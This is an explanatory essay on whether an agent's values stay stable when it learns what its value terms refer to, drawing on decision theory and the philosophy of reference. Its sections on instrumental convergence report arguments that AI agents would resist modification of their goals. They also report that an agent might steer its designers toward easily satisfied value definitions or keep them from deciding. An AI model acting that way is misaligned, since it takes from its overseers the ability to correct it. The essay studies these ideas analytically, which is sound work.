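# Whether an agent's values stay stable when it learns what its value terms refer to

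## What a fixed utility function fixes, and what it leaves to be learned

In decision theory, an agent is anything that has preferences about how the world turns out and chooses its actions in light of its beliefs. Decision theorists usually represent these preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each way the world could be, with higher numbers for what the agent prefers. The function's terms may include "paperclips", "human welfare" or "the planet I am on", and an agent can keep the function fixed while still learning what those terms refer to. What it learns can reverse its behaviour. Whether its values have then changed is a question for decision theory, for the philosophy of reference (the study of how words and thoughts pick out things) and for AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intended.

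### Utilities, beliefs and an umbrella

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a woman deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. Staying dry without an umbrella to carry is worth 10 to her, staying dry with one is worth 5, and getting wet is worth 0. These numbers are her utility function. Her belief that rain has a probability of 0.6 is separate from it.

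The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it.

Now suppose she checks a forecast. The forecaster predicts "dry" before 80% of dry days and 20% of wet days, and today's prediction is "dry". By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on evidence, the new probability of rain is the probability of rain together with a dry forecast, divided by the total probability of a dry forecast: (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.27. Leaving the umbrella is now worth about 7.3, so she leaves it at home. Her choice has changed, though she minds getting wet exactly as much as before.

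The encyclopedia's version reverses the same choice by changing the utilities. The chance of rain stays at 0.6, but the utilities become 8 for dry and unencumbered, 4 for dry with the umbrella and 2 for wet. Taking the umbrella is then worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so again she leaves it. This time she does so because she minds the rain less, compared with the nuisance of carrying an umbrella, and not because she has learned anything about the weather. A neighbour who sees her set off without it cannot tell whether she read a forecast or changed her tastes.

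### The agent on the wrong planet

Suppose designers give an artificial agent the goal of protecting "the planet I am on". An asteroid is heading for planet A, and the agent controls a deflector that can divert it, but only into planet B. The agent thinks it is on A, so it gets the deflector ready. Then it compares the night sky with its star charts, finds that it is on B, and locks the deflector so that nobody can fire it.

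The agent has just stopped protecting the people on A, although the text of its goal in memory is exactly the same. Has the agent changed its values?

The answer depends on what the agent cared about to begin with, which the goal text alone does not determine. The phrase "the planet I am on" is a value term (some writers use "value indicator"), meaning a word or internal representation in the utility function that stands for something the agent cares about. Its referent is the thing in the world that it picks out. A resolution rule takes a possible world and, where needed, the agent's position in it, and returns the referent.

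More than one resolution rule fits the phrase. A "whereabouts rule" returns whichever planet the agent is on. A "designers' rule" returns the planet the designers had in mind when they wrote the phrase, so if they were thinking of A, it always returns A, wherever the agent is. (Philosophers would call concern for A itself *de re*, concern for whatever fits a description *de dicto*, and concern for something defined by its relation to oneself *de se*.) An agent with the whereabouts rule switches its concern from A to B when it reads the star charts. An agent with the designers' rule concludes from the same charts that it is farther from A than it thought, and fires the deflector at the planet it is on.

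Value drift is a change in how an agent ranks fully described outcomes. A fully described outcome leaves open nothing the agent cares about, including where the agent is. One example is "A survives, B is in ruins, and the agent is on B". The agent with the whereabouts rule gives that outcome the same low utility before and after it looks at the sky. It has learned only that firing the deflector would bring that outcome about. This is ordinary learning, which changes the agent's probabilities but leaves the utility of every fully described outcome as it was. The agent's values have therefore not drifted, even if they seem to have changed to an observer on A.

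"Ranks" also has to cover gambles between outcomes. The walker whose tastes changed still ranks staying dry without carrying an umbrella highest and getting wet lowest. But her values have drifted mildly, because she used to leave the umbrella behind only if the chance of dry weather was at least one in two, and now one in three is enough. Doubling all her utilities would not count as drift, because it would change none of her choices.

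Ordinary learning and value drift are easy to confuse from outside because an observer sees only actions, which depend on both probabilities and utilities. Even a dramatic reversal in behaviour can be ordinary learning. Reading the goal text is of limited help, since the rule behind the text can change while the text stays the same. Suppose an agent is on A, and a faulty update switches it from the whereabouts rule to the designers' rule. This is drift, because the agent's ranking of the outcome above has reversed. But both rules return A while the agent stays there, so the drift may not show in its behaviour until it travels, which could be years later.

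### Why an agent would guard its goals

Alignment researchers have a particular reason to care about the difference. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless something explicitly counteracts them, and that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions from modification. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the best-known version of this idea and calls it "goal-content integrity". The argument runs as follows.

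1. The agent has a final goal, something it values for its own sake, and the goal concerns the future.
2. It chooses among actions by how well it expects each of them to serve that goal.
3. How the future goes depends partly on what the agent itself does later on.
4. A later self that still has the goal will probably work for it. A later self with a different goal probably won't, and may work against it.
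5. So the agent, judging by the goal it has now, expects less from a future in which its goal has changed, and it has a reason to prevent the change.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the 2008 paper, Omohundro (2009) illustrated this with an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to burn them, it would work against its original goal rather than merely fail at it. Omohundro (2013) gave a milder example in *Rational agents have universal drives*. A robot that values winning games of chess would resist being made to value checkers too, because valuing checkers would lead it to play less chess.

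Both writers list exceptions. An agent may adopt a desire for retribution and show it to others, because a visible commitment to retaliate deters attack. It may delete part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of resources to store and will hardly ever matter. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Omohundro adds that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products if the alternative were worse by its current values. In nearly all these cases the agent's current goal recommends the change, so the exceptions follow the argument's reasoning even though they contradict its conclusion.

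Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) offer a more direct challenge in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They grant that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but deny that instrumental rationality, the requirement to take the means to one's ends, requires the agent to keep the goal. They argue that an agent that drops a goal and then doesn't pursue it at no point acts irrationally, because it has not failed at any goal it still has.

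In the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic responded with one of the paper's examples, slightly simplified. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic argues that she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall blue and is giving up something she needs to finish painting it.

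The dispute depends on which values an agent uses to judge the future. Another participant in the same discussion expressed this in symbols, where sₜ is the state of the world at time t, Vₜ is the agent's values at that time, and V₀ is its current values. An agent that maximizes the expected sum of V₀(sₜ) judges every later state by its current values, so it has a reason to keep them. If it instead maximizes the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ), it judges each state by whatever it values by then, and would do best to give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy. An expected utility maximizer in the sense used above is the V₀ kind of agent, so the critic is right about it. Whether a given AI system is that kind of agent is an empirical question.

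Gallow supports a weaker claim in *Instrumental Convergence?* He found that when an agent's intrinsic desires are picked at random, instrumental rationality is biased towards preserving desires. This bias falls well short of a guarantee, but the result does not depend on choosing a convenient example. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise lists preserving final goals among the commonly suggested "convergent" goals, meaning goals that are useful for achieving a very wide range of other goals.

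### What the argument leaves open

Every version of the argument relies on the phrase "the goal", whose ambiguity is easy to miss. In the planet case, it could refer to at least three things: the text, the resolution rule or the planet. The star charts replace the planet but leave the text and the rule unchanged.

Bostrom mostly answers the question about the agent with the whereabouts rule. He restricts his argument to final goals and expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely as it gets new information. "Protect A" was a subgoal, which the agent derived from its final goal and a false belief about where it was. The agent therefore has no reason to defend that subgoal and good reason to check its location by looking at the sky. Bostrom notes that information never has negative value in the usual formal models, though these rely on idealizations, such as assuming that the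 agent does not care about knowledge or ignorance for its own sake. In the walker's case, her expected utility is 6 if she consults the forecast and acts on it, and 5 without it. An agent that guards its utility function against editing will therefore also make an effort to find evidence that may reverse its behaviour, because both help it achieve its final goals.

An agent with the designers' rule would keep A itself. The five steps don't favour either of these agents, since they start from an agent whose goal already has definite content and conclude that it has reason to keep that content.

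This gap would be small if goals came with rules for resolving what their terms refer to, but Omohundro did not expect them to. In the 2008 talk, he said that designers may at first encode goals implicitly in some complicated algorithm, and that the system will then want to work out what its goals are before it modifies itself. But an agent that sets out to clarify "the planet I am on" has to settle on a rule, and several rules may fit everything it has done so far. The goal-preservation argument can't be used to determine which rule would preserve the old goal, because it requires that answer as an input.

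The chess robot has the same difficulty. A register inside it counts the games it has won, and if its utility function rewards a high number in that register, the robot can raise the number without playing. Omohundro proposes writing the utility function in terms of what we want to happen in the world. This is sound advice, but it assumes that something in the robot already connects "games won" to games on a board rather than to the register.

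### Four complications

The planet case is about as simple as such cases get. The agent has the concept of a planet and can decide between the two candidates with one look at the sky. Other cases can be harder in at least four ways.

A system that learns its model of the world from data may have nothing in it labelled "planet". Its designers write a value term, training produces a large collection of internal quantities, and something has to match the term to one of those quantities or to a combination of them. A quantity that tracks planets well in the training data may fail to track them elsewhere.

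The agent may also change its ontology, the set of objects, properties and states it uses to describe the world. A better theory may drop an old category or split it in two. Bostrom notes in a footnote that an agent that changes its ontology might change how it represents its goal, so as to translate the old representation into the new ontology. He does not say what makes one translation correct. The standard picture of ordinary learning is little help here, because it assumes a fixed list of possibilities. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues point out in *Preference Change* that most models of rational action take all possible states and actions as given in advance and let preferences change only when beliefs do. They propose a model in which preferences can also change when the agent discovers possibilities it had not foreseen.

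Bostrom observes that software agents can easily switch bodies or make exact duplicates of themselves, and he concludes that keeping the same goals may matter more to such an agent than keeping the same body. But if an agent's goal refers to "the planet I am on", its exact duplicate can be an opponent. If one copy stays on A and the other is sent to B, they will fight over the deflector even though their goal texts and resolution rules are identical.

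Finally, an agent may be able to influence what its value terms come to mean. Suppose the designers plan to tell it later exactly what counts as protecting a planet. Until then, it has a motive to steer them towards a definition that is easy to satisfy, or to keep them from deciding at all. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) discusses agents that learn their values this way and a design meant to remove the motive. The agent maximizes one utility function before the change and a different one after it, and it gains no utility from blocking or encouraging the change. It is indifferent only to the kinds of update that its programmers set it up to accept.

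## Three ways a value term can pick out its object

All four complications concern the rule that connects a value term to something in the world, and "the planet I am on" allows three kinds of rule. Ordinary speech has the same ambiguity. A reporter who wants to meet the mayor may want to meet a particular woman, even if she loses the next election. That wish is *de re* (literally "about the thing"). Or he may want to meet whoever holds the office, which is a *de dicto* wish ("about what is said"). A candidate who wants to *be* the mayor has a *de se* wish ("about oneself"), because she wants something to be true of herself.

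### One phrase, three rules

The agent from the planet case, here called agent 7, started up on planet A and is now on planet B. Its colleague, agent 8, started up on B and is now on A. In a hypothetical mirror world, their locations are swapped, so agent 7 started up on B and is now on A, while agent 8 started up on A and is now on B.

Let w be the possible world that a resolution rule takes as its input. The agent's position in w comes down to a marked agent, i, and a time. Philosophers call a world with these marks a centred world, because the marks say who "I" am and when "now" is. Neither agent moves again in this example, so the time can drop out. The three readings are then:

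- *De re*: r(w, i) = A, whatever w and i are.
- *De dicto*: r(w, i) = the planet that agent 7 is on in w.
- *De se*: r(w, i) = the planet that i is on in w.

The *de re* rule always picks out the same object. The *de dicto* rule picks out an object that depends on the world, and it replaces "I" with a description that anyone could use. The *de se* rule picks out an object that depends on the centred world, which is a world together with the agent's position in it.

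| Rule | Actual world, agent 7 | Actual world, agent 8 | Mirror world, agent 7 | Mirror world, agent 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *De re* | A | A | A | A |
| *De dicto* | B | B | A | A |
| *De se* | B | A | A | B |

The *de dicto* and *de se* rows agree wherever agent 7 is the marked agent, so as long as agent 7 knows its own number, its behavior will not show which rule it has. A clerical error could reveal the difference by leading agent 7 to believe that it was agent 8. If it also knew that agent 8 was on A, the *de se* rule would lead it to protect A, while the *de dicto* rule would have it keep protecting B.

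### Names and hypothetical cases

Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, calls a term a rigid designator if it designates the same object in every possible world. He tests this by asking whether something else might have been the thing in question. Someone other than Nixon might have been the US president in 1970, since Humphrey might have won, but nobody other than Nixon might have been Nixon. So "Nixon" is rigid and "the US president in 1970" is not. Likewise, a planet other than B might have been the planet agent 7 is on, but no planet other than A might have been A. Kripke notes that formal semantics can represent a term as a function from possible worlds to referents, and that this function is constant for a rigid term, as in the *de re* row of the table.

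This matters to an agent because it deliberates about hypothetical cases. Suppose its goal is to protect the most populous planet, and planet A has ten billion people while planet B has six billion. An asteroid strike would leave one billion people alive on A. If the agent applies the description to the world after the strike, the most populous planet is B, which is unharmed, so the goal is satisfied. If "the most populous planet" is a rigid label for A, the agent has failed badly at its goal, because the strike killed nine billion people on the planet it was supposed to protect.

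Kripke also distinguishes using a description to give a term's meaning from using it to fix the term's reference. Suppose someone defines one metre as the length of a certain stick at a certain moment. If someone had heated the stick beforehand, it would have been longer, so in Kripke's view it would not have been one metre long. The definition uses the stick to pick out a length, and "one metre" refers to that length in every hypothetical case, including those in which the stick is longer or shorter.

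### Twin Earth

Words for kinds of stuff can work in a similar way. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that its lakes contain a liquid with a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. An English speaker on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth might have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings. Putnam argued that "water" still referred to H₂O for one and to XYZ for the other, because what the word refers to depends partly on the stuff around the speaker.

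Putnam compared two rules for what counts as water in a possible world. Under the first, water is whatever is the same liquid as the stuff that speakers point to in that world. Under the second, which he chose, water is whatever is the same liquid as the stuff we point to in the actual world.

The choice has practical consequences when the example uses planets instead of worlds. Suppose agent 7 also has the job of keeping water clean, and its designers taught it the word by showing it the lakes on A, which hold H₂O. The lakes on B hold XYZ, and the people there drink it. If the agent's term follows Putnam's preferred rule, the agent should conclude that B's lakes contain no water once it has analysed a sample, and it may let a factory pollute them. If the term covers whatever the locals call "water", the analysis makes no difference. The designers may not have noticed that they had to choose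 between these rules.

If Putnam is right, nobody can work out what an agent's value terms refer to from the agent's memory alone. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, David Lewis (1979) resisted part of this conclusion. We ascribe beliefs to people largely to explain what they do, so he thought beliefs had better be in the head. If the meaning of a sentence depends on anything outside the head, the sentence is a poor guide to the belief it expresses. The two views are useful for different purposes. An engineer needs to know what is inside an agent to predict its next action, but she also has to look at its surroundings to find out whether it is protecting the right thing.

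### Character and content

In *Demonstratives*, David Kaplan studies indexicals, which are words such as "I", "here" and "now". He distinguishes the context in which someone uses a word from the circumstances in which we assess what the person said. The character of an expression is a function from contexts to contents. Its content is a function from circumstances to extensions, and the extension of a term such as "I" is the individual it picks out. "I" has a single character, given by the rule that it refers to whoever is speaking or writing. When agent 7 uses "I", its content picks out agent 7 in every circumstance, and when agent 8 uses it, its content picks out agent 8 in every circumstance.

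Kaplan's sentence "I do not exist" shows why the distinction matters. When Kaplan says it, what he says would be true in any circumstance in which he did not exist, including those in which nobody speaks. It would therefore be a mistake to look for a speaker in such a circumstance to find out whom "I" refers to.

A designer could easily write a resolution rule that mistakenly looks for the agent in the outcome being assessed, and then for the planet under it. Suppose agent 7 can save the planet it is on only by an act that destroys agent 7. The rule finds no agent in that outcome and returns nothing, so the agent sees no value in the sacrifice. A rule on Kaplan's model takes the agent's location from the situation in which it is deliberating, and then evaluates how that planet fares in the outcome. A possible world can therefore have two roles in a rule, as the world in which the agent is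 deliberating and as the outcome it is assessing. Whether the agent should apply the rule again after it moves is a separate question.

### Discovering a referent and guessing one

The same double role allows a kind of value term, the rigidified description, that differs from both ordinary descriptions and plain names. An example is "the planet I was in fact on at launch", where launch is the moment the agent started up. The description picks out an object in the actual world, and the term then stands for that object in every hypothetical case. Kripke mentions Kaplan's operator "dthat", which turns any description into a rigidified one.

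When agent 7 uses the term, it returns A in all four columns of the table, exactly like the *de re* rule. If the mirror world were the actual one, the term would return B in all four. Agent 7 cannot tell from its goal text which of these rows it has. It has to find its launch log or reconstruct its journey, and until then it should weight each planet by the probability that it started up there. It does know without investigating that if it started up on a planet at all, it started up on the one it is supposed to protect. Kripke similarly observes that whoever fixed the metre by the stick knows automatically that the stick was one metre long at that moment, though he finds it plausible that, in some sense, this person has learned nothing new about the world.

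Having the agent settle what its value term refers to at launch, and never reopen the question, would be simpler but would give it a different rule. Suppose a faulty star chart leads agent 7, on its first morning on A, to guess that it is on B. If it permanently writes "B" into its goal, it will protect B even after it discovers the fault. It will know that it started up on A and cares about B only because of a bad chart, but neither fact will give it a reason to switch. An agent with the rigidified description would correct itself and protect A.

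The designers can guess wrong in the same way. Suppose they want to protect the planet where their factory is, and they type in "B" because they wrongly believe the factory is there. The agent then gets the wrong constant. If they instead want to protect B for its own sake, the constant is right wherever the factory is.

Locking in a guess prevents anyone from redirecting the agent later by forging its launch log. If the agent has the rigidified description instead, a forged log can change its belief about the referent but not the referent itself, so the agent has its own reason to check the log against other evidence. The same is true of the "designers' rule" if we read it as "the planet the designers in fact had in mind", and an agent with that rule could ask the designers.

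A rigidified description also needs a fallback. Putnam considers someone who says "this liquid is called water" while unknowingly pointing at a glass of gin. The speaker does not intend that definition to stand, and Putnam says one of a series of fallback conditions then applies. If agent 7 turns out to have started up on a space station, "the planet I was in fact on at launch" picks out nothing, and its designers should have decided in advance what the agent should do in that case.

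### Knowing which agent one is

An agent has to connect its goal to itself before it can act, even if the goal is impersonal. Perry (1979), in *The problem of the essential indexical*, argues that some indexicals are essential, meaning that no description can replace them, and that they have a special connection to action. In his example, Perry followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker, and he finally realised that he was that shopper. Sider, in *Perry on the Essential Indexical*, points out that something in Perry's beliefs must have changed, because he stopped following the trail. But Perry had already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess.

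Suppose agent 7 cares only about A itself, and learns that A will survive only if agent 7 fires its deflector by noon. If it doesn't know that it is agent 7, it has no reason to fire. Even an agent with a *de re* value therefore seems to need a *de se* belief. It doesn't need a *de se* value, because it can use "I" to work out what to do while caring only about A. Its ignorance need not be about place or time, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* makes about the shopper. For example, agent 7 could know its exact coordinates without knowing that it is agent 7.

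*The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (2021), a revised version of a 1990 article, disputes the link between indexicals and action. It argues that the relations to the world that someone must take into account to act are not, in general, the relations that indexicals have to their referents. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry maintains that there are, at least in the sense he originally had in mind.

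The wiring of an artificial agent partly supports the critic. Agent 7's commands reach agent 7's deflector through a cable, so the agent needs no symbol for itself to send them there. But an agent that identifies the responsible party by description, as Perry did in the supermarket, still has to connect that description to itself. The wiring also means that a goal text can be *de se* without containing the word "I". A robot that tries to keep its thermometer reading steady cares about the temperature wherever the robot is.

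Lewis extends the point from belief to desire. He imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. Both like their world as it is, and neither much cares which god he is. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire, but he still would not want the world to be any different.

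Suppose agents 7 and 8, like the gods, know everything about their world except which agent each of them is, and they learn that an asteroid will hit planet A. If they care about A itself, they know the impact is bad. If they care about the planet agent 7 is on, they know the impact is harmless, because agent 7 is on B. If each cares about the planet it is on, neither can tell whether the impact is bad.

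A utility function that assigns one number to each possible world cannot represent this last concern. Lewis draws a remedy from W. V. Quine's example of a cat that wants to get onto a roof to escape a dog. In a world with many similar cats, one may be on a roof while another is in a dog's jaws, so the cat seems both to want that world and to fear it. Marking one of the cats as the centre removes the conflict. Lewis concludes that decision theory can stay as it was, except that probabilities and utilities attach to centred worlds. For the same reason, a full description of an outcome in the planet case had to include the agent's location.

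His own example of a choice that requires centred worlds involves Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library. Lingens has worked out that he is either on the sixth floor at Stanford, where the way out is down, or on a lower floor of the stacks at Widener, where it is up. He also knows that there is a lost amnesiac in each place. If both go down, only one gets out. The good case and the bad case for Lingens are in the same world, about 3,000 miles apart.

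### Copying human values into an AI

Phil Goetz applied these distinctions to alignment in *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and in a longer companion essay. He asked what happens when people copy their values into an AI and those values refer to the people themselves. Suppose an AI observes human behavior and notices that humans care a great deal about human suffering. Goetz considers three things it might conclude.

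On the *de re* reading, humans simply care about humans, and an AI that adopted this value would too. But Goetz thinks the AI would reject this reading as implausible. He argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans cared almost exclusively about one of Earth's species and it happened to be their own. On the *de dicto* reading, humans care about anything that has some quality, f, and humans happen to have it. An AI that adopted this value might find that AIs have more of f than humans do, and come to favour AIs. On the *de se* reading, humans care about their own kind, so an AI that adopted this value would care about AIs. Goetz considers this reading the most probable because it requires no coincidence and fits evolutionary theory.

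The objection to the *de re* reading confuses how people came to care about something with what they care about. A mother usually comes to love a child because it is hers. If the hospital tells her five years later that it gave her the wrong baby, she will probably go on loving the child she raised. To borrow Kripke's distinction, "my child" fixed the object of her love but is not what she loves about the child. Human concern for humans may be similar. Evolution and upbringing would then explain why people came to care about humans, so this would not be a coincidence, and the concern could still be for humans themselves.

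The *de dicto* step depends on what f is. If f is the capacity to suffer, AIs that cannot suffer don't count, and AIs that can would count alongside humans rather than in their place. Humans lose out only if f comes in degrees, AIs have more of it, and having more gives them priority. That is possible, and humans bring it about in Goetz's fable by claiming that their values rest on such a quality. But if humans really valued f this way, the AI would be following their values.

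In the *de se* step, the AI copies the character of human concern and puts itself in the speaker's place. It could copy the content instead. An AI that learns that humans favour their own kind can represent what they want as the welfare of humans, and pursue that. Goetz's probability is about what humans value, so we can't infer from it what the AI will come to value. An AI's "own kind" is also unclear. It could mean all AIs, copies of the same program, or anything that can hold a conversation.

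A commenter on *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto* made this reply about inverse reinforcement learning. In this method, the AI starts with a model of the world and of what a person can do in it, assumes that the person is roughly rational, and infers what the person wants. The commenter said that an AI that watches "human24" trying to get a cookie will learn to want human24 to get a cookie, and won't want one for itself unless someone deliberately makes it want one. The commenter conceded that the problem could arise for vaguer proposals to have an AI "learn human values and then want that".

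Goetz answered that such a formula is enough only in toy worlds. Elsewhere, he said, the AI has to know why human24 wants the cookie, how hungry she is and whether she cares about her health, or it will pursue cookies for her without limit. To understand what she wants, it must still work out whether her desire is *de re*, *de dicto* or *de se*. He is right that this matters, because if she raises money for "my city" and then moves away, the AI needs to know which city she now wants to help. But whichever kind of desire she has, the AI is still helping human24, so his reply does not restore the conclusion that it will favour AIs.

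Goetz also doubted that a coherent agent could promote values it disagrees with. Decision theory allows this, since one agent's utility function can give weight to how well another's preferences are satisfied. His worry is more serious for a system that learns to imitate humans, because it can copy the first-person form of a desire along with the behaviour. Goetz suspects that inverse reinforcement learning, though much harder than people had realised, may be the only method with a chance of working, so he and the commenter disagree less than their exchange suggests.

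### What evidence can still settle

Suppose agent 7 wakes up with no idea where it is. It can look at the sky and consult star charts, a register of each numbered agent's location, and its own launch log.

If its value is *de re*, nothing it reads will change which planet matters, but it still has to recognise A. Its memory can hold only a label, an image or a set of coordinates that leads to the planet. On Lewis's account, a belief about a particular thing is a belief about whatever stands in a suitable relation to the believer, such as "the mountain I live on top of". "The shortest spy" does not qualify. "The murderer" may, depending on how close the investigator is to solving the crime, and Lewis thinks the boundary is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* explains that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus. An agent could likewise have two names for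 A without knowing it, and might then send an asteroid into A under one name in order to save A under the other.

If the agent's value is *de dicto*, it can use the register to find which planet agent 7 is on without knowing its own number. A new entry can change which planet it cares about. Evidence can also show that nothing fits the description or, if the goal is to protect the most populous planet, that two planets tie.

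Under the *de se* rule, an agent with a complete atlas of the galaxy still has to find out where it is on the map, as Lingens does. If the sky is clear, it can do this by comparing the charts with the sky overhead, without using the register.

The agent needs the launch log, or other evidence about the past, to work out what the rigidified description refers to, because the sky shows only where the agent is now. Once the agent has established that it started up on A, learning that it is now on B changes which way it should point the deflector but not which planet it should save. It would try to save B instead only if it found that it had been wrong about where it started up.

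## What new evidence does to a fixed utility function

Learning about a value term is simplest when there is only one agent, the term refers to a single date, and the agent has already thought of every possibility. Suppose an agent's goal is to shield "the planet I am on at launch", where launch is again the moment the agent started up. It started up in a windowless hangar on either planet A or planet B, and its one shield can cover only one of them.

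### The formula

Let E be the agent's evidence and a an action. The expected utility of the action is then

EU(a | E) = Σ P(w | E, a) × U(w, r(w)),

where Σ stands for a sum over all the possible worlds w. P(w | E, a) is the probability of world w given the evidence and the action. The resolution rule r returns the planet on which the agent started up in w. (It doesn't need a marked agent or a time as a further input, because neither varies in this example.) U(w, r(w)) is the utility of w when that planet is the one that counts. Here it is 1 if the shield covers that planet and 0 if it doesn't.

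New evidence can change only the probabilities the agent assigns to worlds. The rule still returns A for every world in which the agent started up on A, and a world in which the shield covers the wrong planet still has a utility of 0. But the agent doesn't know which world is the actual one, so evidence can change its opinion about the referent without changing the referent.

Arbital's *Moral uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work, describes agents like this as pursuing a utility function that takes different values in different sets of possible worlds. In its example, eating cake gives an agent a utility of 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy, and 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. This agent has a reason to look into political history even if it cares only about cake. In *Ideal target*, the alignment theorist Yudkowsky calls the utility function that such an agent would have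 in the actual world its "ideal target". If the agent in the hangar started up on B, its ideal target is a shield over B, even while it is shielding A.

### One star reading

The agent knows that its manufacturer starts up 80% of such agents on A and 20% on B. With no other evidence, the agent assigns an expected utility of 0.8 to shielding A and 0.2 to shielding B, so it prepares to shield A.

A camera on the hangar roof can now send it a star reading, which is wrong one time in ten. If the agent is on A, the reading points to B with probability 0.1, and if the agent is on B, it points to B with probability 0.9. Multiplying these by the agent's initial probabilities gives the probability of each combination:

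| | Started up on A | Started up on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading points to A | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Reading points to B | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.26 |

If the reading points to B, the probability that the agent started up on B rises to 0.18/0.26, or 0.692. Shielding A is now worth only 0.308, so the agent shields B instead. If the reading points to A, the probability of A rises to 0.72/0.74, or 0.973, and the agent shields A as planned.

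A reading that points to B reverses the choice because it is nine times as likely on B as on A, which outweighs the initial odds of four to one in favor of A. With a poorer camera, wrong three times in ten, a B reading would raise the probability of B only to 0.14/0.38, or about 0.37, so the agent would still shield A.

Suppose the good camera indicates B, and then a second camera, equally accurate and with independent errors, indicates A. The two readings cancel out, so the probability of A returns to 0.8 and the agent moves the shield back. An observer outside the hangar may think the agent has no settled values.

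### Unchanged utilities

Someone inspecting the agent's probabilities and utilities would find three signs of ordinary learning. One, which is true by definition, is that the utility of every fully described world is the same before and after the evidence. There are four such worlds here, because the agent started up on A or B and the shield ends up over A or B. The two in which the shield covers the right planet have a utility of 1, and the other two have 0.

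A convenient way to check this is to ask the agent which planet it would shield if it were certain that it had started up on A. It will answer "A" whatever readings it has taken. Asking how much it values a shield over A is a poor test, because the answer depends on the agent's probability that it started up on A, which falls from 0.8 to 0.308 after a B reading.

### Beliefs that do not shift on average

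Another mark concerns the agent's expectations about its own later beliefs. Before the reading arrives, the agent knows that its probability for A will become either 0.308 or 0.973. The average of these, weighted by how likely each is, equals its present probability:

0.26 × 0.308 + 0.74 × 0.973 = 0.08 + 0.72 = 0.8.

The agent's expected later probability of A must equal its current probability of A, because multiplying each later probability by the chance of its reading gives an entry in the "Started up on A" column of the table, and those entries add up to the current probability. Yudkowsky points out in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* that a high chance of a small shift in one direction must balance a low chance of a large shift in the other. Here the agent has a 74% chance of raising its probability of A by 0.173 and a 26% chance of lowering it by 0.492, and these cancel out.

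Yudkowsky's example of people who broke this rule comes from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The accusers treated an evil life as proof of guilt, but they treated a good life as proof too, because witches try to appear virtuous. An agent that became more confident of B whichever way the reading pointed would be making the same mistake. In *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about statisticians. If an analyst finds reason to adjust her probabilities merely by thinking about data she might collect, her original model was faulty or incomplete. The rule holds whether she considers the next observation or the next 100 billion.

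This mark is harder to check from outside because the average has to use the agent's own probabilities. Someone who knows that the agent started up on B should expect the reading to raise its probability for B from 0.2 to about 0.63 on average. A steady trend towards B in a single agent is therefore no sign of a fault, since the agent may just be discovering the truth. To show a fault, an inspector would have to look at many agents, 80% of them on A, and find that their average probability for B had shifted.

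The same rule can apply to uncertainty about values. In *Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough*, Armstrong considers an agent that thinks two utility functions are equally likely to be correct. To conserve expected ethics, the probability it expects, on average, to assign to each function later must equal the probability it assigns now. A commenter on the post notes that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had already called roughly this principle Weak Desire Reflection, and the corresponding one for evidence Belief Reflection. In the hangar, the two principles coincide because the candidate utility functions are "a shield over A" and "a shield over B", and the agent's probability for each is its probability of having started up on that planet.

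An agent can pass this test without learning anything. If a coin toss moved the agent's probability for A to either 0.9 or 0.7, the average would still be 0.8, even though the coin has nothing to do with the planets.

### Why free evidence never looks harmful

The remaining mark is that an agent never expects free evidence to make things worse. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), and the table above can illustrate his proof.

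If the agent acts without the reading, it must use the same column for both rows. Column A totals 0.80 and column B totals 0.20, so the best it can do is 0.80. If it waits for the reading, it can pick the larger entry in each row. It shields A after an A reading, for 0.72, and B after a B reading, for 0.18, which totals 0.90. Picking the largest entry in every row can never give a smaller total than taking every entry from one column.

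The general proof has the same structure. Let f(j, k) be the expected utility that action j contributes through the cases in which the observation has result k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The left side is the value of looking first and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, notes that the left side is strictly greater unless the same actions are best whatever the result. With the poorer camera, A is best after either reading, so the reading would change the agent's beliefs without helping it make this decision, and the expected utility stays at 0.80.

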